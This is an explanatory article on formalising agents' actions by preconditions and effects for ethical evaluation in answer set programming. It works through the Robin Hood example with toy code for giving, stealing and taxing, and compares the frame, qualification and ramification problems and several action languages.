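# Describing agents' actions by preconditions and effects for ethical evaluation

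## Actions, states and moral judgement: the basic concepts

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot, a program or a person. Before a program can judge an agent's behaviour, someone has to describe the agent's possible actions in a formal language. The usual method, taken from research on automated planning, lists each action's preconditions, which must hold before the action can take place, and its effects, which are the facts that the action makes true or false. Researchers in machine ethics, which tries to build machines that can work out the morally best action, use these descriptions and add moral judgements to them.

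Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016) give a small example in *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, a program about Robin Hood and his neighbours. Agents can give to, court, tax or steal from one another, or wait. Suppose Robin is choosing whether to give to Paul, who is poor, steal from Prince John, who is rich, or wait. He can give only if he is not poor himself, so what he can do depends on the facts. Whether an action is permitted depends on the rules in force. A law against theft forbids him to rob the prince but does not make the robbery impossible. The law also does not settle whether he ought to give or wait, and according to some moral theories, he ought to break it.

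An action is *possible* if its preconditions hold, *permitted* if the norms in force allow it, and *right* if an ethical principle, or a ranking of several principles, selects it from the available actions. A norm here is a rule that permits, forbids or requires an action under stated circumstances. The 2016 program has no separate category for permitted actions. It determines which actions are possible, which the agent desires and which are moral, then picks the right one from these.

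### States, actions and plans

A state is a description of the world at one moment, given as a set of facts such as "Paul is poor". Gelfond and Lifschitz, in *Action Languages* (1998), formalize this idea as part of a transition system. The system consists of a set of states, a function that gives the value of every changeable fact in every state, and a set of triples (s, A, s′). Each triple means that doing action A in state s can lead to state s′. An action A is executable in s if at least one triple starts with s and A, and it is deterministic in s if at most one does. One can draw the system as a graph, with states as points and actions as labelled arrows between them.

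Listing every arrow by hand would be hopeless for any world of interesting size, and preconditions and effects are the shorthand. In Robin's world, giving has the precondition that the giver is not poor and is someone other than the receiver. Its effects are that the receiver becomes rich and the giver becomes poor (a drastic gift, but the example is a toy). If Robin gives to Paul, the state changes like this:

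| Fact | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Robin is poor | false | true |
| Paul is rich | false | true |
| Prince John is rich | true | true |

Nobody wrote down that the prince stays rich. The last row follows from a convention, which Gelfond and Lifschitz state as a definition of the new state s′. For every fact P:

- s′(P) is true if P is among the action's effects;
- s′(P) is false if "not P" is among them;
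- s′(P) equals s(P) in every other case.

The third line answers what logicians call the frame problem, the problem of saying what an action leaves alone without listing it all.

The convention also keeps facts true that the modeller forgot to change. "Paul is poor" was true before the gift, and neither of the two effects mentions it, so by the third line it is still true afterwards, and Paul is both rich and poor. The modeller can repair this with a third effect, "Paul is not poor", or with a general law that nobody rich is poor. In Gelfond and Lifschitz's language B, such laws produce indirect effects of an action. The gap does no harm in the published Robin Hood listings, because they only compare effects with desires and never compute the next state. A moral test that counted the poor after each action would give the wrong number, because it would still include Paul.

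A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. In an example where Robin is poor and the goal is "Paul is rich", stealing from Prince John would end Robin's poverty. Robin cannot give to Paul at the start, but stealing and then giving is a plan that works, because the theft brings about the precondition of the gift. Deciding whether a good last step can redeem a bad first one requires judging the plan as a whole. Cointe and colleagues do not address this question because, for simplicity, their model treats behaviour as single actions.

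### Beliefs and desires

An agent of this kind works from stored data rather than directly from the state of the world. The literature describes these data with words from psychology, which do not imply that the agent has an inner life. A belief is a stored fact about the environment or other agents, a desire is a stored goal, and an intention is the action the agent has chosen. Programs built on this scheme are called "BDI" agents, after the three initials. *A roadmap towards ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2015) classes them as cognitive agents, which reason with models of their world and of what their actions change. Reactive agents, by contrast, respond to events with preset behaviours. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that interact in a shared environment.

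Robin believes that Paul is poor, that Prince John is rich and that he himself is not poor. The program checks preconditions against the agent's beliefs, so an action counts as "possible" if its preconditions hold according to those beliefs. A false belief about who is poor will put the wrong actions on the list of possible actions.

In the program, an agent can desire an action or a state. Robin desires to court Marian and to steal from any rich agent, while Prince John desires to be rich and Friar Tuck desires not to be. An action also counts as desirable if it produces a desired state, so a gift to Prince John is desirable from his point of view even though nobody entered it as a desire. Cointe and colleagues insist on keeping desires separate from moral values, so that an agent can explain how it reconciled what it wanted with what it considered good.

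### Reading an answer set program

The Robin Hood program, like much of the work in this area, is in answer set programming (ASP). ASP is declarative. As Lifschitz (2019), in *Answer Set Programming*, explains, the programmer describes what counts as a solution and leaves the search for one to a piece of software, the solver. Potassco, the University of Potsdam's collection of ASP tools, introduces the language with a program of four lines:

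```
innocent(Suspect) :- motive(Suspect), not guilty(Suspect).
motive(harry).
motive(sally).
guilty(harry).
```

The first line is a rule, and the last three are facts. In the rule, `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and". The head comes before `:-` and the body comes after it. `Suspect` is a variable because it begins with a capital letter, whereas `harry` and `sally` name particular individuals. Before solving, the software replaces the variable with each name in turn, producing one rule about Harry and one about Sally. Sally has a motive and nothing in the program proves her guilty, so the rule yields `innocent(sally)`, but it yields nothing for Harry. The answer set contains the three facts and `innocent(sally)`.

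An answer set is a set of statements that satisfies every rule and in which every statement has a non-circular derivation. Gebser, Kaminski and colleagues (2015), in their guide to the Potsdam tools, illustrate the second requirement with the two rules "a if b" and "b if a". Their only answer set is the empty one, because a and b could be derived only from each other. A program can also have several answer sets. The rules "a if not b" and "b if not a" have two, one containing a and the other containing b, and programmers use this pattern to give the solver alternatives. A rule without a head is a constraint, which excludes any candidate solution in which its body holds. `!=` means "is different from".

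ASP has two kinds of negation, and the later listings depend on the difference. The word `not` means that the program contains no proof of a statement. A minus sign in front of a statement means that the program has proved it false. Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991), in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, added the minus sign because traditional logic programming had no direct way to deal with incomplete information. Take a program that contains the facts `poor(paul)` and `-poor(robin_hood)` and has nothing to go on about Marian's means:

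| X | `poor(X)` | `-poor(X)` | `not poor(X)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `paul` | holds | fails | fails |
| `robin_hood` | fails | holds | holds |
| `marian` | fails | fails | holds |

The two kinds of negation give different results in Marian's row. In the 2016 program, the precondition for giving is `not poor(A)`, so Marian can give because the program can't derive that she is poor. If the modeller had written `-poor(A)`, she could not give, because the program can't derive that she isn't poor either. The difference matters little in the Sherwood example, but it would matter for a nursing robot that hands out a drug. The precondition `not allergic(Patient)` would let the robot give the drug to a patient whose medical record is blank, whereas `-allergic(Patient)` would not. If a program derives both a statement and its `-` negation, it has no answer set.

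The word `not` is also one reason people working on ethics chose ASP. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, point out that ethical rules are defaults, which allow exceptions. "Lying is wrong unless it saves a life" becomes a rule with the condition `not saves_life(X)`. Given a lie and no further information, the solver derives that the lie was wrong. If we add the fact that it saved a life, the solver no longer derives this, even though the rule hasn't changed. This could not happen in classical logic, where adding a premise never removes a conclusion.

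### The good and the right

Moral philosophers distinguish a theory of the good, which specifies what is valuable or bad, from a theory of the right, which gives criteria for what to do. Cointe and colleagues illustrate the difference with a starving orphan who takes an apple from a supermarket. One can judge stealing to be bad under a theory of the good and still judge this theft acceptable under a theory of the right.

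Their program separates the theory of the good from the theory of the right. The theory of the good consists of moral values, such as generosity, and moral rules that classify some actions as moral or immoral in some situations. In this theory, the modeller labels giving as generous, and stealing and taxing as not generous. The theory of the right consists of ethical principles for weighing moral actions against desired and possible ones. Robin's case needs both theories because his moral rules favour a gift to Paul, his desires favour robbing Prince John, and neither determines which should take priority. Under the ranking of principles that the program assigns to him, the gift is right. A ranking headed by a principle that favours desires would permit the robbery.

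Theories of ethics fall, by tradition, into three large families.

- **Consequentialist ethics** judges an option by its consequences and selects the one whose consequences are morally best.
- **Deontological ethics** judges an agent by whether it respects the obligations and permissions that apply to the situation.
- **Virtue ethics** asks whether the agent acts and thinks in accordance with values such as wisdom, bravery or justice.

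Each family uses a different part of the encoding, the written formal description of the situation. A consequentialist test depends on the effects, so an effect that the modeller left out cannot change its verdict. A rule against stealing needs only the name of the action and perhaps some circumstances, so it gives the same verdict on Robin's theft however badly the encoding describes what happens to the money. A test of virtue needs a link between actions and values, which the modeller has to supply because nobody can compute it from preconditions and effects alone.

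### Where the methods come from

The format of preconditions and effects goes back to STRIPS (Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver), a planning program for a robot that moved about and pushed boxes. The standard account is *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971), which followed a technical note by Nilsson and Fikes in October 1970. The note describes each operator, its term for an action in the planner, by its name, preconditions and effects. The effects are a list of statements to add to the description of the world and a list of statements to delete. The planner looks for a sequence of operators that turns the initial description into one from which the goal follows. An earlier system by Green needed special axioms for everything an action left unchanged, such as objects staying where they are when the robot moves. Nilsson and Fikes avoided these axioms by listing only what an action changes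 and treating everything else as unchanged.

Gelfond and Lifschitz took the next step in 1993 with a small language called A, which they translated into logic programs. Baral and Gelfond (1993), in *Representing Concurrent Actions in Extended Logic Programming*, extended it the same year to actions that happen at once. Statements in A have the form "A causes L if F", where A is an action, L a fact or its negation, and F a condition. The clause with "if" allows effects that depend on circumstances, an idea that Gelfond and Lifschitz credit to Pednault. One could write that a tax causes poverty if the taxpayer has no savings, and the same tax would then ruin Paul and leave Prince John as he was. If E(A, s) is the set of effects that action A has in state s, the new state s′ must satisfy

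E(A, s) ⊆ s′ ⊆ E(A, s) ∪ s.

Everything the action causes holds afterwards, and anything else that holds afterwards was already true. According to Lifschitz, the term "answer set programming" dates from 1999, three years after the first solver.

The concept of a norm came from work on multi-agent systems, whose designers needed agents built by different people to cooperate and wrote rules for them much as a club or a firm does. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, defines a norm as a constraint on behaviour that regulates the social order within such a system. Boissier and colleagues describe a model from 2002 in which an organisation of agents has one part for obligations and permissions, and other parts that specify how information flows and how agents coordinate. Norms of this sort need not be moral, and many only keep agents from obstructing one another.

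The first working programs in machine ethics appeared in the mid-2000s. MedEthEx, which Anderson, Anderson and Armen presented in 2005, gave advice on medical dilemmas. It scored each option by a weighted sum of the duties satisfied, and it learned from training cases which option should take precedence. In Nallur's example, a patient refuses an antibiotic that could save their life, and the program would advise the nurse to try again to change the patient's mind. MedEthEx remained a proof of concept and was not tested on human users. Bringsjord and colleagues used formal logic to block actions that broke given rules, but had difficulty with even simple contradictions between rules and situations. In 2007 Ganascia encoded Aristotelian rules, Kant's categorical imperative and Benjamin Constant's objection to Kant in ASP.

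Some early logic programs for ethics did not describe actions in a reusable way. Dyoub and colleagues object that in Pereira and Saptawijaya's formalisation, the programmer explicitly states both the link between an action and its consequences and the ethical character of the outcome, so each new case needs its own program. Describing actions with variables avoids some of this work. For example, a modeller can write the effects of giving once, for any giver and receiver, and then apply them to Robin and Paul or to any agents added later.

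## Writing down an action: giving, stealing and taxing

Cointe and colleagues describe the action of giving in four statements, shown here with longer variable names than in the original:

```
action(give).
condition(give,Giver,Receiver) :-
    agent(Giver), agent(Receiver),
    Giver!=Receiver, not poor(Giver).
consequence(give,Giver,Receiver,rich,Receiver) :-
    agent(Giver), agent(Receiver).
consequence(give,Giver,Receiver,poor,Giver) :-
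    agent(Giver), agent(Receiver).
```

The first statement introduces the name `give`. The second is the precondition, written as `condition`. It requires that the giver and receiver be different agents and that the program be unable to derive that the giver is poor. It does not restrict the receiver's wealth, so Robin can give to Prince John as well as to Paul. The remaining statements, written as `consequence`, are the effects. Each has five arguments: the action, the giver, the receiver, the new fact and the agent whom the fact concerns. The first effect makes the receiver rich, and the second makes the giver poor.

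Each effect names the agent it concerns, so other rules can look up who gains and who loses. The program uses this to infer that Prince John would welcome a gift. The same rule also implies that he desires to give to himself, because only the precondition, not the effects, requires giver and receiver to differ. This error is harmless as long as later rules also check that the action is possible, as the one ethical principle printed in the paper does.

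The listing has no amounts, so a gift of one coin and a gift of a castle both make the receiver rich and the giver poor. Robin can therefore give only once and cannot divide his money between Paul and Marian. The listing also has no effect that removes the old fact that Paul is poor.

The program also has no step to a next state. In the first effect, `rich` is a name inside a longer statement, whereas Robin's belief about the prince is the statement `rich(prince_john)`, and no printed rule turns one into the other. Simply adding such a rule would break the program. Robin's beliefs include `-poor(robin_hood)`, and a rule that carried out his gift would add `poor(robin_hood)`. The program would then derive both a statement and its negation, so it would have no answer set. It can include both facts only if each is marked with the time at which it holds.

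### A version with coins

The program below is an illustration and not part of the 2016 paper. It numbers the states and counts coins. Prince John starts with 100 coins, Robin with 20 and Paul with 5, and the treasury starts empty.

```
agent(prince_john).  agent(robin_hood).  agent(paul).
coins(prince_john,100,0).  coins(robin_hood,20,0).
coins(paul,5,0).           coins(treasury,0,0).
step(0..1).

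possible(give(A,B,N),T) :- agent(A), agent(B), A!=B,
                           coins(A,M,T), N=1..M.
:- occurs(X,T), not possible(X,T).

transfer(A,B,N,T) :- occurs(give(A,B,N),T).
coins(A,M-N,T+1)  :- coins(A,M,T), transfer(A,B,N,T).
coins(B,M+N,T+1)  :- coins(B,M,T), transfer(A,B,N,T).

touched(A,T) :- transfer(A,B,N,T).
touched(B,T) :- transfer(A,B,N,T).
coins(X,M,T+1) :- coins(X,M,T), step(T), not touched(X,T).

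poor(X,T) :- agent(X), coins(X,M,T), M<10.

occurs(give(robin_hood,paul,10),0).
```

The fact `coins(paul,5,0)` means that Paul has 5 coins in state 0. An agent can give any whole number of coins from 1 to the number he has. The constraint rules out any action that occurs without being possible. In the last line, Robin gives Paul 10 coins. This creates a transfer, which the program uses to compute new balances of 20 − 10 = 10 for Robin and 5 + 10 = 15 for Paul. The rule with `not touched` copies every other balance into the next state.

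Poverty now depends on the coins, whereas in the published listing every gift makes the giver poor. The program counts an agent as poor if he has fewer than 10 coins, an arbitrary threshold. Paul is poor in state 0 but not in state 1. Nothing has to be deleted to record this change, because the solver works out who is poor afresh in each state. Robin ends up with exactly 10 coins, so he is not poor, but giving one more coin would have made him poor.

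Some encodings express preconditions only as constraints. In *Dynamic Epistemic Logic with ASP Updates* (2019), for example, a constraint prevents a thief from taking a diamond unless he is in the vault. Constraints are enough for finding a plan, but a program that judges conduct also needs the list of `possible` actions, since whether Robin acted well depends partly on what else he could have done.

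### Stealing and taxing

Cointe and colleagues print no listing for stealing or taxing, but their table of Robin's options suggests some of the preconditions. Robin can steal from Little John, Marian, Peter and Prince John, but the table has no row for stealing from Paul, the only poor agent. Little John and Marian are not rich in this program, because Robin desires to rob anyone rich and the table shows no such desire for these two. Stealing therefore probably requires that the victim is not poor. The table has no rows for taxing. This may be because only nobles can tax, which would explain why the program records that Prince John is noble even though no printed rule uses that fact.

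The following rules are a reconstruction in the style of the coin program. They use an office, held by a sheriff, in place of nobility.

```
possible(steal(A,B,N),T) :- agent(A), agent(B), A!=B,
                            coins(B,M,T), N=1..M.
transfer(B,A,N,T) :- occurs(steal(A,B,N),T).

possible(tax(A,B,N),T) :- collector(A), liable(B), A!=B,
                          coins(B,M,T), N=M*20/100, N>0.
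transfer(B,treasury,N,T) :- occurs(tax(A,B,N),T).

collector(sheriff).  liable(prince_john).  liable(robin_hood).
occurs(tax(sheriff,prince_john,20),1).
```

Side by side, the two acts look like this:

| | Steal | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| Who can do it | any agent | a holder of the office of collector |
| To whom | any other agent with money | a person liable to the tax |
| How much | any amount the victim has | 20 percent of what the payer has |
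| Who loses the coins | the victim | the payer |
| Who receives them | the thief | the treasury |

If the sheriff taxes Prince John after Robin's gift, the balances develop as follows:

| State | Prince John | Robin | Paul | Treasury | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: start | 100 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 125 |
| 1: after the gift | 100 | 10 | 15 | 0 | 125 |
| 2: after the tax | 80 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 125 |

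The total stays at 125 because every transfer subtracts from one balance what it adds to another. If the modeller forgot the rule that subtracts the coins, Robin would have no balance in state 1. The total would drop to 115, and any count of the poor would leave Robin out.

Stealing and taxing use the same transfer, and neither requires the owner's consent. If a thief took 20 coins from the prince and put them in the treasury, the last row of the table would be identical. A moral test that uses only final balances must therefore give both acts the same verdict. To distinguish them, the test needs the name of the act, the collector's office, the payer's liability or some later effect, such as what the treasury buys. The 2016 program labels both acts as not generous, so its value label doesn't distinguish them.

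The agent's office also determines what kind of act is performed. If Robin takes 20 percent of the prince's money, he is stealing, even if he calculates the percentage correctly, because he does not hold the office. Whether a person without the office is unable to tax or only forbidden to do so is a question of power and permission.

When a program judges Robin, it can treat the sheriff's tax as part of the circumstances rather than as an action. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) therefore divides the vocabulary into fixed facts, the actions of the agent who decides, and events, which include everything other agents do. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, use "exogenous" actions, which happen automatically at set times if their preconditions hold. In their version of the trolley problem, a bystander can pull a lever, while the trolley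 advances at times 1 and 2 whatever the bystander does. A tax collected on a set day would fit the same format.

### The frame problem

McCarthy and Hayes named the frame problem in 1969. Green's early system handled it with formulas such as "whoever is married before a gift is married after it", one for each property that each action leaves unchanged. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, a world with M actions and N properties needs almost M × N of these formulas, because most actions leave most properties unchanged. The 2016 program has five actions and at least five properties (rich, poor, married, male and noble). The action changes the property in only a few of these 25 pairs, and each of the others would need its own formula.

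The coin program needs only the single rule containing `not touched`, which by default keeps a balance the same unless a transfer involves it.

Defaults of this kind caused a problem at first. Suppose Robin has no money. He steals some, waits, and then gives it to Paul, which ends Paul's poverty if Robin still has the money. We expect Paul to be better off. But in another possible history, the money disappears while Robin waits, so the gift fails and Paul stays poor. Each history has one exception to persistence: Paul's poverty ends in the first, and the money disappears in the second. A logic that only prefers fewer exceptions therefore does not favor the first. Hanks and McDermott discovered this problem in the 1980s using an example about shooting a turkey called Fred, and it became known as the Yale shooting problem.

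One family of solutions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* describes in detail, requires every change to have a cause. Waiting does not cause money to disappear, so this requirement rules out the second history. The coin program avoids the problem in a similar way, because only a transfer can make a purse `touched` and waiting creates no transfer. ASP rules also run from body to head, so the solver cannot reason backwards from "Paul is still poor" to "Robin must have lost the money".

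Under inertia, bad facts persist unless an action removes them. Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024), in *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, model an agent that can take only actions whose added facts suit its values. In one example, the agent reaches its goal, but an unacceptable fact from the starting state remains because no action in the plan removes it. Such an agent might never make anyone poor but still leave Paul as poor as before. Wyner and colleagues therefore define a stricter class of actions, which must also delete any unacceptable fact among their preconditions.

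### The qualification problem and conditional effects

To give Paul 10 coins, Robin must have them. He must also reach Paul, the purse must not have a hole in it, and Paul must accept the gift. Nobody can complete this list, and the qualification problem is the difficulty of stating an action's preconditions despite that. McCarthy's example was starting a car by turning the ignition key.

A default helps here too. The modeller adds `not prevented(give,A,B,T)` to the rule for `possible` and then lists obstacles separately:

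```
prevented(give,A,B,T) :- refuses(B,A,T).
```

Another obstacle can be handled by adding a rule, without changing the old ones. *Human Emotion Verification by Action Languages via Answer Set Programming* (2026) has a similar device called an inhibition rule, which marks an action as blocked whenever certain facts hold. The drawback is that the program treats an unrecorded obstacle as absent, so it will conclude that Paul gets his coins even if Robin's purse has a hole that nobody recorded.

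The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the usual formalisms do not distinguish between an action that one cannot attempt, such as boarding a plane in London while in Sydney, and one that is likely to fail, such as withdrawing money from an account without enough in it. Moral judgement needs this distinction. In the coin program, nobody can steal from an empty purse, so if Robin puts his hand into one, the program contains no act to condemn, although most people would say he had tried to steal.

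The modeller can repair this by moving the condition from the precondition to the effect:

```
possible(try_steal(A,B),T) :- agent(A), agent(B), A!=B, step(T).
transfer(B,A,M,T) :- occurs(try_steal(A,B),T), coins(B,M,T), M>0.
```

With `try_steal`, anyone can try to empty anyone else's purse, but coins move only if the purse contains some. The transfer is a conditional effect, meaning that it happens in only some of the states where the action is possible. A moral rule can apply to `try_steal` whether or not the attempt succeeds, though a test of consequences still shows no loss if the purse was empty.

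Lindner and colleagues write a conditional effect as φ ▷ v:=d, meaning "if φ holds beforehand, variable v takes the value d". Pulling the trolley lever has two such effects:

lever=l ▷ lever:=r and lever=r ▷ lever:=l

To find the next state, one checks every condition against the current state, then applies the effects whose conditions hold. If the lever points right, only the second condition holds, so the lever moves left and all other variables keep their values. The modeller has to make sure that the conditions of conflicting effects can never hold together, because the next state could then have the lever pointing both left and right.

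### The ramification problem

Gifts have indirect effects as well as direct ones, and the ramification problem is how to derive the indirect ones without listing them for every action. In the coin program, the end of Paul's poverty is an indirect effect, which the solver derives from his balance. Without coins, one can use static laws, which state how facts in the same state depend on one another. Here is giving in Gelfond and Lifschitz's language B, using the notation of *Answer Set Planning* (2022), for any two different agents X and Y:

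```
executable(give(X,Y), {¬poor(X)})
causes(give(X,Y), rich(Y), ∅)
causes(give(X,Y), poor(X), ∅)
caused({rich(X)}, ¬poor(X))
caused({poor(X)}, ¬rich(X))
```

The first three lines match the published listing, and ∅ means "no further condition". The last two are static laws: being rich causes a person not to be poor, and being poor causes a person not to be rich.

*Diagnostic reasoning with A-Prolog* gives an equation for the next state σ′ after action a in state σ, in a closely related language:

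σ′ = Cn(E(a, σ) ∪ (σ ∩ σ′))

E(a, σ) is the set of direct effects, and σ ∩ σ′ is the set of facts that persist. Cn adds everything that follows from these by the static laws. Because σ′ appears on both sides of the equation, we propose a next state and check whether the equation holds.

Paul is poor and not rich before the gift, and the direct effect on him is `rich`. If we propose that he is rich and not poor afterwards, no fact about him persists, so we start with `rich` alone and the static law adds `¬poor`. The result matches the proposed state, so that state passes. If we propose that he is both rich and poor, `poor` persists, but the law adds `¬poor` and produces a contradiction. The static law therefore removes the old fact `poor`, which the published listing left in place.

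The last law is easy to leave out, because both laws seem to mean that nobody is rich and poor at once. Without it, Robin can still give, because he was neither rich nor poor and becomes poor. Prince John cannot give, even though his stated precondition holds. The gift makes him poor, but nothing causes him to stop being rich, and the other law rules out a state in which he is both, so the action has no possible next state. *Multi-valued Action Languages in CLP(FD)* (2009) notes that the preconditions written in B are necessary for an action but not sufficient. A modeller who tested the encoding only on Robin would miss the error, and a moral test would then excuse the prince for keeping his money on the grounds that he could not give it away.

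An action can also indirectly affect people who aren't involved in it. Suppose "poor" means having less than half the average holding of the three men. At the start, the average is about 41.7 coins, so the poverty line is about 20.8 and Robin, with 20 coins, is poor. If the sheriff taxes Prince John before anyone gives coins away, the average falls to 35 and the line to 17.5. Robin is no longer poor, although he hasn't received a coin. Under a test based on the number of poor people, the tax would count as helping him. Whether it should depends on what the modeller wanted "poor" to measure.

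Some modellers avoid the problem by writing remote outcomes directly into the action. In *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022) criticise encodings of the trolley problem in which the death of the person on the side track is an intrinsic effect of pulling the lever. This makes pulling the lever much like shooting someone. They recommend that the lever affect only the trolley's movement and that the death follow from later events. Similarly, if "Paul's children go hungry" is a direct effect of a tax, the collector starves the children even in a state where the treasury feeds them. It would be better for the tax to move coins and for another rule to derive hunger from a lack of money and food.

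### Choosing a language

The modeller also has to choose a language, and each makes some acts easier to describe than others.

| Language | Convenient for | Awkward for |
|---|---|---|
| STRIPS | simple acts in a plan | indirect effects, amounts |
| SAS+ | facts that exclude one another, conditional effects | amounts |
| Action language B | indirect effects shared by several acts | simultaneous acts |
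| Situation calculus | comparing alternative acts | simultaneous acts, missing information |
| Event calculus | records of what happened and when | comparing acts that nobody performed |

In STRIPS, as Wyner and colleagues present it, an action consists of four sets: facts that must be true, facts that must be false, facts it makes true and facts it makes false. Robin's gift to Paul, which took five laws in B, becomes:

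```
must be true:   {}
must be false:  {poor(robin)}
made true:      {rich(paul), poor(robin)}
made false:     {poor(paul), rich(robin)}
```

This is shorter and easier to check by eye. But the modeller has to work out the last set by hand, and again for stealing, taxing and every other act that changes someone's wealth. The static laws in B cover all of these at once. Also, a STRIPS state lists only what is true and treats everything else as false, so if there is no record of Marian's wealth, she counts as not poor.

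Lindner and colleagues extend the planning formalism SAS+ with moral values for judging plans. Each SAS+ variable has exactly one value at a time, so changing Paul's wealth from `poor` to `rich` removes the old value without a separate deletion or static law. Amounts are harder to model, because each effect assigns a fixed value. If purses can hold up to 125 coins, a gift of 10 needs 116 conditional effects for the giver alone, one for each balance from 10 to 125. The language in *Multi-valued Action Languages in CLP(FD)* avoids this by letting the modeller write effects as constraints on numbers.

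The situation calculus, which McCarthy and Hayes described in 1969, has a name for the outcome of every action. Result(a, s) is the situation that follows if someone does a in situation s. Robin's theft and his gift therefore lead to two situations that a single set of formulas can compare, even though he will perform at most one of the acts. Reiter found a compact way to deal with the frame problem in this language in 1991. For each changeable fact, one formula covers all the actions that affect it. If giving were the only such action, the formula for poverty would be:

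Holds(Poor(x), Result(a, s)) ↔ a is a gift by x, or Holds(Poor(x), s) and a is not a gift to x

A person is poor after an action if he has just given his money away, or if he was already poor and nobody gave him any.

The event calculus, which Kowalski and Sergot introduced in 1986, represents dated events on a single timeline. An event can make a fact true or false, and the fact stays that way until another event changes it. This suits questions about the past, such as whether Robin was liable on the day the sheriff came. To ask what would have happened if Robin had given instead of stolen, one has to write a second timeline and compare the two.

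Sarmiento and colleagues note that B does not allow simultaneous acts, and neither does the basic form of PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which many planning programs share. Richer languages allow them but also include uncertain outcomes or actions that take time, so Sarmiento and colleagues designed a language between basic PDDL and its extension PDDL+. The coin program also mishandles simultaneous acts. If Robin gives Paul 10 coins and Prince John gives him 20 in the same step, the program derives two balances for Paul, 15 and 25, when he should have 35. To fix this, the modeller would have to add up all the transfers into and out of a purse before computing the new balance.

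Choosing one of the action languages does not rule out using an ASP solver. *Modular Action Language ALM* (2015) sets out a mechanical translation, in which the effect gets the number of the next state, the conditions get the number of the current one, and the action moves into the body of the rule. For example, "taxing causes Paul to be poor if he has no savings" becomes:

```
poor(paul,I+1) :- occurs(tax,I), -savings(paul,I).
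```

The translation also adds the inertia rules, so the modeller doesn't have to write them for each new act.

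## Separating what an agent can do from what it may do

The coin program's rules for taxing specify who can tax whom and how much, but not whom the sheriff ought to spare. A modeller who wants to add "do not tax the poor" can put the restriction in the precondition of taxing, in a separate rule about permission, or in a test on the effects of taxing, and the choice changes the verdicts. Suppose Prince John has 100 coins, Robin has 10 and Paul has 5. All three are liable to tax at 20 percent, and anyone with fewer than 10 coins counts as poor.

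| Tax on | Balance | Restriction in the precondition | Separate permission rule | Test on effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prince John | 100 → 80 | possible | possible, not forbidden | passes |
| Robin | 10 → 8 | possible | possible, not forbidden | fails: the tax makes him poor |
| Paul | 5 → 4 | impossible | possible, but forbidden | passes: he was poor already |

The precondition and the permission rule both depend on the taxpayer's wealth before the tax, so they protect Paul and not Robin. The test on effects protects Robin instead, which amounts to replacing the rule "do not tax the poor" with "do not tax people into poverty".

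### In the precondition

The modeller adds one condition to the rule for taxing:

```
possible(tax(A,B,N),T) :- collector(A), liable(B), A!=B,
                          coins(B,M,T), N=M*20/100, N>0,
                          not poor(B,T).
```

The tax on Paul then drops off the list of possible actions, which is called regimentation. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, contrast it with norms that agents can disobey, which need monitoring and sanctions. They assume regimentation in their simulated tax society, and they note that it is often technically feasible in virtual environments but not very representative of real life. For example, a tax office's software can be built with no way to bill Paul, but that wouldn't stop a sheriff from taking his money in person.

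The idea comes from work on robots that share a building. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) had in mind a Stanford project to put about 100 mobile robots in one building, with members of the department each programming their own. No single programmer could plan for all the robots, and robots that negotiated whenever they were about to collide might spend most of their time negotiating. Shoham and Tennenholtz therefore proposed social laws, such as "keep to the right", which every programmer obeys and expects the others to obey.

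Formally, a social law is a set of pairs (a, φ), at most one for each action a, where φ is the most general condition under which the law prohibits a. The tax rule is the pair (tax B, B is poor). A function T(s, a, law) gives the set of states that can follow when an agent does a in state s while the law is in force. It has to meet two requirements:

- if s satisfies φ, then T(s, a, law) = ∅;
- if law₁ is stricter than law₂, then T(s, a, law₁) ⊆ T(s, a, law₂).

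Under the first requirement, a prohibited action leads to no state, just like an action whose precondition fails. The second describes how all agents benefit, because the actions still allowed have fewer possible results. Without traffic rules, a car that turns left at a junction may complete the turn or collide with another car. With suitable rules, the only possible result is a completed turn. A stricter law leaves an agent fewer actions but makes their results more predictable.

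Shoham and Tennenholtz proved such guarantees for robots on an n × n grid. One of their traffic laws sends all robots around the grid on the same winding path, so they never collide even if they cannot sense one another, but on a 100 × 100 grid a robot may need almost 10,000 steps to reach its destination. Under a less rigid law, robots can choose their route on one leg of the circuit, and each reaches its goal within 4n time units, or 400 on the same grid.

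A law can also be too strict. A ban on all movement would prevent every collision, but the robots couldn't go anywhere. Shoham and Tennenholtz call a law useful if an agent can always get from any important state to any other by a legal plan, whatever the other agents do. If the important states for the sheriff are "the treasury is empty" and "the treasury holds 20 coins", sparing the poor is a useful law as long as the prince has his 100 coins, but not if everyone liable has become poor. Finding a useful law is NP-complete in general, so no known method does it in polynomial time for every case. The problem becomes tractable if, for example, the robots' states and the relevant laws divide neatly into components.

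All these guarantees depend on the agents obeying the laws. Shoham and Tennenholtz left open what happens if some do not, and Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out that agents with different designers may find some laws irrational to follow.

Writing a moral rule as a precondition also leaves the program unable to represent disobedience. Suppose a witness reports that the sheriff took a coin from Paul as tax, and the modeller enters `occurs(tax(sheriff,paul,1),0)`. The constraint that only possible actions occur then leaves the coin program without an answer set, so it cannot judge the sheriff's violation. It could not explain his good behaviour either, because taking the coin is also "not possible" when Paul's purse is empty. If the treasury were empty during a siege and only Paul were within reach, a planner with this precondition would find no plan and would not show that a moral rule was the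 obstacle.

### As a separate permission

The modeller can instead leave the precondition alone and write:

```
-permitted(tax(A,B,N),T) :- possible(tax(A,B,N),T), poor(B,T).
violation(X,T)           :- occurs(X,T), -permitted(X,T).
```

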